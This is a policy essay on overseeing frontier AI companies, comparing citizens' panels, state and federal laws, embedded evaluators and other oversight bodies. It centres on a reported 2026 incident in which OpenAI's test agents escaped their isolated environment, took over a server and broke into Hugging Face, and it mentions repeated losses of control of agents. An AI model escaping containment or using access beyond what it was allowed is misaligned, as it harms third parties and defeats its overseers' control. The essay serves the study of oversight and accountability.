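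The political theorist Hélène Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have proposed supplementing or replacing OpenAI's appointed board members with a worldwide citizens' assembly, according to Democracy Without Borders. Replacing the board seems unwise, since directors have to handle confidential information and sometimes act within hours. A panel could do more good by deciding in advance how much weight to give people not yet born and how much risk of catastrophe a release may carry. OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's directors would then apply those decisions to each model. The company's certificate of incorporation could require them to do so, and let only a later panel change the decisions. An outside body would have to run the lottery that selects the panel and write the question its members consider.

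The panel would also need members from many countries, which is difficult but possible. In 2021 a group of organisations held a Global Assembly on the climate with 100 people from around the world, using population maps to choose the locations they were drawn from. The assembly had no formal power over the climate negotiations.

Nobody knows whether people would be as generous in a decision of this size as they were in experiments. Balmford and colleagues paid players a bonus of at most one dollar. They cite research in which larger stakes made little difference, but those stakes were far smaller than the value of an AI release. Most panel members would not own shares in the company, so they would have less to gain from a risky choice than the players did. But a member with a serious illness could have much more to lose from a delay.

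Competition between companies may be a harder problem. In Hauser and colleagues' game, two people outside the vote were enough to ruin most pools, and a panel that bound only OpenAI would leave its rivals free. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argue that most developers and governments would prefer a shared slowdown if they could trust the others to keep to it. They propose a worldwide assembly, independent of developers and governments, as a witness all sides could believe. They doubt that evaluators hired by the companies can reassure a rival government. But an assembly of ordinary people can't tell whether a developer is secretly training a larger model, so it would still depend on inspectors with access to the companies.

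## Regulators and inspectors inside the companies

A worldwide citizens' assembly would need inspectors, who usually work for governments. Elected governments also have a good claim to represent the public, so perhaps they should use binding law to do the oversight that OpenAI and Anthropic have given to charity directors and trustees.

### The case for elected governments

The argument for regulation goes roughly like this:

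1. Voters choose a government and can remove it. The public can do neither with Anthropic's trustees or the directors of OpenAI's charity.
2. A law covers every developer that operates in a country, so a careful company does not lose customers to a careless one. Anthropic's trust has no say over OpenAI.
3. A government can demand documents, impose fines and ban a product. Private trustees have only the powers that the company's founders gave them.
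4. Repealing a law takes a public vote, while a few people can agree in private to weaken a trust.

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people to oversee such decisions is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a race between a few unregulated companies is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, and that Anthropic's chief executive should not be the one to set its pace.

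Most of this argument is right, but its weak point is the electorate. The laws that now apply most directly to OpenAI and Anthropic come from California, New York and the European Union, which together have about 6% of the world's population. The two companies' missions cover everyone, including people not yet born.

Often this makes no difference, because an American regulator who protects Americans from extinction also protects people everywhere else. But interests diverge over which countries get a model first, or how hard to compete with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", which restrict China's access to advanced chips. An American official could support this by considering only American interests, but someone who represented all of humanity would also have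 to weigh the harm to 1.4 billion people in China.

Regulators can count harm to foreigners if their government tells them to, but a new president can reverse that instruction. When judging new rules, American agencies have put a dollar value on the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, compared an estimate of worldwide damage with a later one, made under a new president, that covered only damage to the United States. At the same discount rate, the estimate had fallen from about $50 a tonne to about $7.

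### What developers must do now

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its strictest rules to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks, and follow it. When it releases a new model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessment and any role outside evaluators played in it. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. New York's RAISE Act is similar.

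| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
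| Can officials take a model off the market? | Not under this law | Not under this law | Yes |

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $1 million about every eight minutes. At that rate, the maximum European fine would be about $2 billion.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. The weakness of this approach is that the company writes the promises it has to keep. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the European rules. It is narrower than the company's older Preparedness Framework. It leaves out the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities and mostly covers models released outside the company. OpenAI may still keep its older promises,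 but the penalties in SB 53 apply to the newer document, so a company's lawyers have a good reason to promise less under a law like this.

SB 53 protects some people abroad. Its definition of catastrophic risk has no geographical limit, so a disaster that killed 60 people in Manila would count. But only California's attorney general can seek fines under the law. The European definition depends on a significant impact on the EU's own market, so the same disaster might not qualify. Neither law appoints anyone to speak for foreigners or people not yet born.

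### Three proposals in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It grew out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws on developing AI models for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework so far but thought overriding the states would make it do more harm than good.

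Trahan has since revised the bill, and two competing bills have appeared. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared all three in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so much would depend on the regulator and the auditors. Its supporters include Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom, who wants a competitive market of independent verifiers, according to Capitol Releases. An auditor can estimate a danger to people abroad, but its job is to check the company, and those people are not its clients.

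Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A representative of humanity could then be heard before each approval decision, as Israel's commissioner was before parliament voted. But the bill does not create such a representative, and the officials who approve models would answer to the American president.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest. It would put government evaluators inside the companies, let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Liability might help an injured nurse in Manila if an American court would hear her case, though the villagers in Gujarat lost theirs because it mainly concerned conduct in India. Limits on speed would probably do more for people born in 2100, who cannot sue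 now. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so they would not begin until mid-2028 even if Congress passed it in January.

Congress could fix part of this at fairly low cost by requiring the regulator to state, for each approval, what it assumed about harm outside the United States and how many years ahead it looked. A commissioner for future generations could then challenge those assumptions.

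### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

In November 2026, Amodei proposed an outline for a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced models. Under it, the government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

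Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic, Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules or regulators that end up serving the industry they are supposed to control, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Amodei had expected the accusation, and wrote in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic's support for regulation had attracted it before.

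Parts of the plan would favour large companies. Suppose, hypothetically, that audits and evaluators cost each developer $50 million a year. That would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its recent rate, but about 8% of the revenue of a hypothetical rival that takes in $600 million a year. Exempting smaller developers from some rules would reduce this advantage.

The charge is less convincing against the speed limits. Whoever has the strongest model gains the most from using it to build the next one, so a compulsory wait probably hurts the leader most. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race, which means it has the most to lose from this rule. It could still benefit if the wait stopped a rival from catching up through a sudden breakthrough.

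Sacks's and Karpf's objections also support different conclusions. If the danger is that Amodei has too much influence over the rules, that doesn't justify having no rules, because Congress can write them without him.

Government testers would be one way to limit the industry's influence over testing. Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a framework that relied on private assessors, said that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent because there are only about five leading labs. It also warned that the effectiveness of a requirement to test models before release depends on the capacity of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. If CAISI cannot keep up, officials will either delay harmless models or approve dangerous ones without testing them properly.

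### What bank examiners can do

An embedded evaluator is an outside tester who has much the same access inside an AI company as its staff. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking. American regulators station examiners at the largest banks. The examiners read internal documents, question employees and report to the agency that employs them. The bank cannot choose or remove its examiners, and the agency can order it to fix a problem or restrict its business.

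Even close supervision does not always work. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. They had legal powers and much of the information they needed.

Evaluators at AI companies have less to work with. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had started work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and covers METR and three others. The terms differ, as the three best-documented arrangements show.

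| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, training data and records | A few models, including at least one used only internally, and selected tests |
| Company's control over reports | No veto, but can require redactions in set categories | Can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redactions; no publication of results on internal-only models |
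| What the evaluator can reveal about the limits | Whether it thinks a redaction is justified | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the METR team has company equipment and office space. According to Сизов, Anthropic can redact several categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built.

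At OpenAI, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks like contract work. He welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. Transluce confirms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

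OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. An employee who wants to warn the public may therefore need the protected reporting channels in SB 53.

### How much the public learns

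METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tested these terms three weeks after the announcement. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that rivals could use the confidential details to speed up their own work.

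That is a serious reason, since publishing a faster way to build AI could increase the danger the report was meant to assess. METR also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But they have to trust METR's judgement of the redacted evidence, much of which METR said had several plausible interpretations.

Gyges (2026) had already questioned that trust in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quoting METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and arguing that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objected that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The October terms, which came a month later, address some of this criticism by ruling out a veto, but METR's access still depends on a voluntary commitment. The Apollo and Transluce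 pilots at OpenAI will expire, and OpenAI can choose not to renew them, whereas a bank cannot end its examinations because it dislikes the findings. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

### Who acts on the findings

None of these evaluators can stop a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

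Giving evaluators a veto would not solve the whole problem, because they have no mandate from the people at risk. In the invented example of a delayed release, an evaluator's better estimate of the risk might settle the question. If it did not, the decision would depend on how much future people count, and expertise in testing models does not give evaluators the authority to decide that.

So the evaluators need to report to a representative who has that authority and can act on it. Anthropic gives wider access, but OpenAI's arrangement is better in one respect, because Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Transluce can also take complaints about access directly to the committee. The committee has no known staff of its own to examine the findings, but it could at least ask Transluce to explain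 them.

At Anthropic, the trustees and the directors they elect would be the natural people to read METR's unredacted evidence. Regular meetings with METR would partly make up for the trustees' lack of technical expertise. A regulator should also receive the evidence, because officials bound by confidentiality can read trade secrets without passing them to rivals.

An evaluator's report is of little use to the committee or the trustees if it arrives after customers have started using the model. The agreements could require the company to hold a major release until the representative has read the findings and replied in writing. The representative would have a deadline of perhaps two weeks, so that a missing reply could not block the release indefinitely.

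## The forms applied to one incident and one quiet decision

OpenAI announced its first embedded evaluators in November 2026. Four months earlier, AI models it was testing internally had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI has since published a detailed timeline with several dates on which someone could have stopped the tests, so we can ask which representatives might have stopped them.

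### Who knew what, and when

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and from OpenAI's technical report on the breach. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is the source for 16 July.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an AI agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
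| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a cybersecurity test. They advised that OpenAI did not need to stop it |
| 4 and 5 July | The agents' activity brought down an internal server. Responders found signs that agents had taken control of it, and took it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests after making repairs |
| 11 to 13 July | The agents broke into Hugging Face |
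| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which it had reported to the police. It did not know whose model was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 and 20 July | Another alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and then to connect them with the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible |

The accounts differ on how OpenAI found out about the incident. In his lawsuit, the California Attorney General says OpenAI reported learning of its loss of control from Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, its own alert came first, and the two companies then found they were investigating the same stolen credentials.

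The leaders who handled the server failure did not understand the significance of the agents' messages, although another team had noticed some of them in May. OpenAI concedes in its post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but the technical report published the same day uses "could have".

OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help check its main findings. It also let two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, study how the agents behaved. But the nonprofits agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Mission Local gives the period they studied as 26 June to 13 July, while *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives it as 7 to 13 July. Neither period includes May, so the public still depends mostly on OpenAI for information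 about the earliest warnings.

### Who could have acted before the break-in

The analysis below considers what might have happened, and hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Someone who heard about the activity in late May would have had more than six weeks before the break-in began on 11 July. The alert on 27 June left two weeks, and the restart on 7 July left four days.

Embedded evaluators would have had the best chance of learning about the activity in late May, because they could have read the same records as the team that noticed it. They could have questioned the advice of 27 June but not overruled it. They might also have agreed with it, since the responders already knew about the messages and still saw no need to stop.

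A more useful question would have been why OpenAI was not running its monitoring software on these tests. The software checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. If the evaluators had missed this or kept quiet, the safety committee of OpenAI's charity or a regulator would have had to act.

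The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) probably had the authority to block the restart on 7 July, because its remit covers developing models as well as releasing them. It could realistically have heard of the problem no earlier than 5 July, when OpenAI opened a security incident. But the committee's chair is entitled only to the safety information that the company's directors receive, and the directors may have received nothing. Outsiders do not know whether anyone told the committee before the attack. Afterwards, OpenAI (2026) said it was briefing the committee regularly.

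If the committee had known and done nothing, the charity's full board could have intervened, but most of its members also direct the company. In practice, the attorneys general would have been the next to act. OpenAI is now writing clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. Those rules should require the committee's approval before a test restarts whenever a model has escaped its test environment.

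Trustees like Anthropic's would have been in a weaker position. If such a trust had elected most of OpenAI's directors, the trustees would have learned of the problem from those directors, so no earlier than about 5 July and more likely after 20 July. They could have demanded an explanation and replaced directors, but they could hardly have done so within four days. If they had done nothing, only the company, its founders and a few very large shareholders could have enforced the trust, and they would have had little reason to sue over an internal test. This matters in practice for Anthropic too, because Not For Private Gain reports that Anthropic's models have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

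A worried employee could have complained to an ombudsman in late May. The ombudsman could then have asked for the records and recommended a pause, which OpenAI could have refused. If the ombudsman had ignored the complaint, the employee could have gone to the state's attorney general. Hugging Face could not have complained about OpenAI until 20 July, when OpenAI told it that the two companies' investigations were probably connected. It could also have sued as an injured company.

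Hugging Face was an unusually capable victim. It detected the intrusion itself and used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. A small hospital might have noticed such an intrusion much later, and a complaint body that relied on the hospital would also have learned of it late.

A citizens' panel could not have met in time to stop the tests. It could have helped only by setting a rule months earlier, such as one requiring a test to stop when a model reaches the internet without permission and to restart only with an outsider's approval. OpenAI has since adopted a narrower rule for the most severe alerts, under which responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The panel would have dissolved by the time of the tests, so someone else would have had to enforce its rule if OpenAI broke it.

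### Why the regulator did not have to be told

If the activity in late May had counted as a critical safety incident under California's SB 53, the 15-day reporting deadline would have fallen around 10 June, a month before the attack. A report on the 27 June alert would have been due on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems.

The state does not think that even the completed attack counted. Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why the law arguably did not apply. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth has several conditions, all of which an incident must meet:

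- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring.
- This happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.
- It showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena think the last condition is the hardest to meet, because the breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries. They also object that the law requires the developer to report only if the model was deceptive or dangerous, when officials often need a report before they can judge whether it was.

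Even with a report, SB 53 would not have let officials stop the tests. A regulator that could block risky training, as some bills in Congress propose, might have ordered a pause in June. If it had not, attorneys general could still have investigated.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that the breach would have fallen under his earlier bill, SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI revealed the breach though no law required it to, and then asked the state to strengthen SB 53. OpenAI deserves some credit for both, but a reporting system should not depend on the goodwill of the company that had the accident.

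### Who would have arrived after the attack

California's attorney general could have learned about the May activity in one of his regular meetings with OpenAI's staff, if they had thought it worth raising. Otherwise, the earliest he could have learned about it was 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed it. He has since investigated, subpoenaed documents on 30 September, and filed a lawsuit on 16 November, 118 days after the disclosure.

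That came too late to help Hugging Face, but it may help the next victim. Rob Bonta, the attorney general, is asking a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of unfair competition law. If a court counted 80 violations each by the charity and the company, the total would be only $400,000, so the requested order matters more.

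Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office during the investigation that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. He also complains that the company answered his subpoenas only with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. An OpenAI spokesperson said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

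Other officials could have acted if Bonta had not. On 3 August, fifteen states demanded transparency from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced its own subpoena three weeks later. None of them had to wait for California, which is a strength of having many attorneys general. But only Delaware and California have agreements with OpenAI about its charity.

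A commissioner for future generations would probably have learned of the breach from the news. Even a law requiring developers to notify the commissioner before each major release would not have helped, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. After 21 July, the commissioner could have demanded that OpenAI say publicly whether it could have lost control of the model permanently. If the commissioner had stayed silent, a parliamentary committee could have asked the same question.

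A guardian would have come last, because no court could have appointed one for this dispute until California sued on 16 November. A guardian could now oppose a settlement that, for example, brought the state money but kept the full list of incidents secret. The judge could replace a guardian who did nothing.

### A decision with no incident and no complainant

The breach had a date, a victim and a public announcement. The next case is invented and has none of these.

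Suppose a company's AI agents run a third of the experiments for its next model, and researchers check every experiment. In March 2027 the managers propose letting agents run two-thirds of the experiments and having researchers check only one in ten. They expect this to finish the next model five months sooner. The board agrees. The company releases nothing, breaks no promise and hurts nobody. But its models could pass on to later models a flaw that no human has noticed, and people in 2045 could depend on systems they cannot correct.

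Suppose also that all the representatives discussed so far exist and have their usual powers. Several of them would have nothing to do:

- The ombudsman would have no injured person to hear from and no broken promise to investigate. An employee who felt uneasy would probably have too little evidence to qualify for SB 53's special protection.
- The guardian would have no lawsuit to join.
- The attorney general might hear of the decision at a meeting but would probably have no breach to sue over. By 2045, the ten years that California allows for charity cases could have run out.

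The commissioner would be responsible for exactly the people at risk, but would not learn of the decision unless the law required the company to report internal changes as well as releases. The citizens' panel would matter only if an earlier panel had limited how much research AI could run without human checks.

Regulators might learn something from the summaries of internal risks that large developers must send under SB 53. But according to the text published by Counsel Stack, the state must limit access to these summaries to staff with a specific need to know. Arnold and Llerena also point out that, under laws of this type, a company has a reason to make fewer or less careful assessments if it has to report only the ones it makes and no law sets a minimum standard for them.

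They also expect companies will often use more capable models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards. The difference may grow as AI speeds up the companies' research. A regulator that watched only public releases would then know least about the most important models.

The embedded evaluators would probably notice the change, and METR has already studied how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. But the evaluators could only report it. Only the directors, including those a trust had elected, could stop it, and they had just voted for it. At a company like OpenAI, the SSC could object if the decision concerned "safety and security", but the managers could reply that it was a matter of research planning.

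So this decision would remain with people inside the company unless the regulator had power over the pace of research. Outsiders became involved in the Hugging Face breach, though late, because there was an attack to respond to. No such event would alert them to this decision, so someone would have to specify in advance when they must be told. A law or the company's certificate of incorporation could require the company to notify the evaluators, the SSC and the commissioner before letting AI run more than a set share of its research or reducing human checks below a set level.

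### Combining the forms

The table compares the forms mostly as they work now. The row for regulators is based on a hypothetical law that would put evaluators inside the companies, because current evaluators depend on voluntary agreements.

| Form | Mandate | Selection | Information | Power | Enforcement | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose trust (Anthropic) | Balance profit with public benefit | Trustees choose successors after consulting the company | Directors' accounts and some advance notices | Elects four of seven directors | The company, founders, trustees and very large shareholders | Depends on the trust agreement |
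| Controlling charity (OpenAI) | All of humanity | Its own board | What the company's directors receive | Appoints directors; its safety committee can halt releases | Two attorneys general | Its board can give up control after 21 days' notice |
| Attorney general | A charity's beneficiaries and the state's own interests | Voters in one state | Meetings and subpoenas | Can negotiate and sue | Voters | Long-standing office, but priorities change |
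| Commissioner | Future people, usually of one country | Government or parliament | Mostly from public bodies | Can advise and sometimes delay | Weak | Two of three independent offices closed |
| Guardian | One ward | Usually a court | Court documents | Can argue and object to settlements | A judge | Often ends with the case |
| Complaint body | People with a complaint | Often the institution it reviews | Complainants and internal files | Usually recommends | Often the institution's own board | The institution can restrict or merge it |
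| Citizens' panel | The question it receives | Lottery | What the organisers and experts present | Recommends, unless others agree to be bound | Nobody, once it dissolves | Dissolves after reporting |
| Regulator with embedded evaluators | The public in one country or region | Elected government | Records and staff inside the company | Could fine a company or stop its work | Courts and voters | Lasts until repeal |

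The most useful pairing is embedded evaluators with a body that can stop work immediately, such as the SSC. The evaluators might have known about the Hugging Face problem in May, and the committee could have refused the restart in July. Without the evaluators, the committee depends on what managers choose to tell it. An attorney general or regulator with the power to demand documents should back them up, since both may become too close to the company.

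A citizens' panel and a commissioner also complement each other. The panel could decide how much weight to give people not yet born and how much risk is acceptable. After the panel disbanded, the commissioner could check the company's decisions against those answers, with less room to substitute personal opinions. They would still need the evaluators for information and a regulator to enforce the rules.

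For harms that have already happened, an ombudsman could establish the facts, an attorney general could use them to sue, and a guardian could speak for people whom a settlement might leave out. Together, they would do little about the quiet decision.

Adding a purpose trust to a controlling charity would achieve much less, because both work mainly by choosing directors and both would hear about a problem from the same managers.
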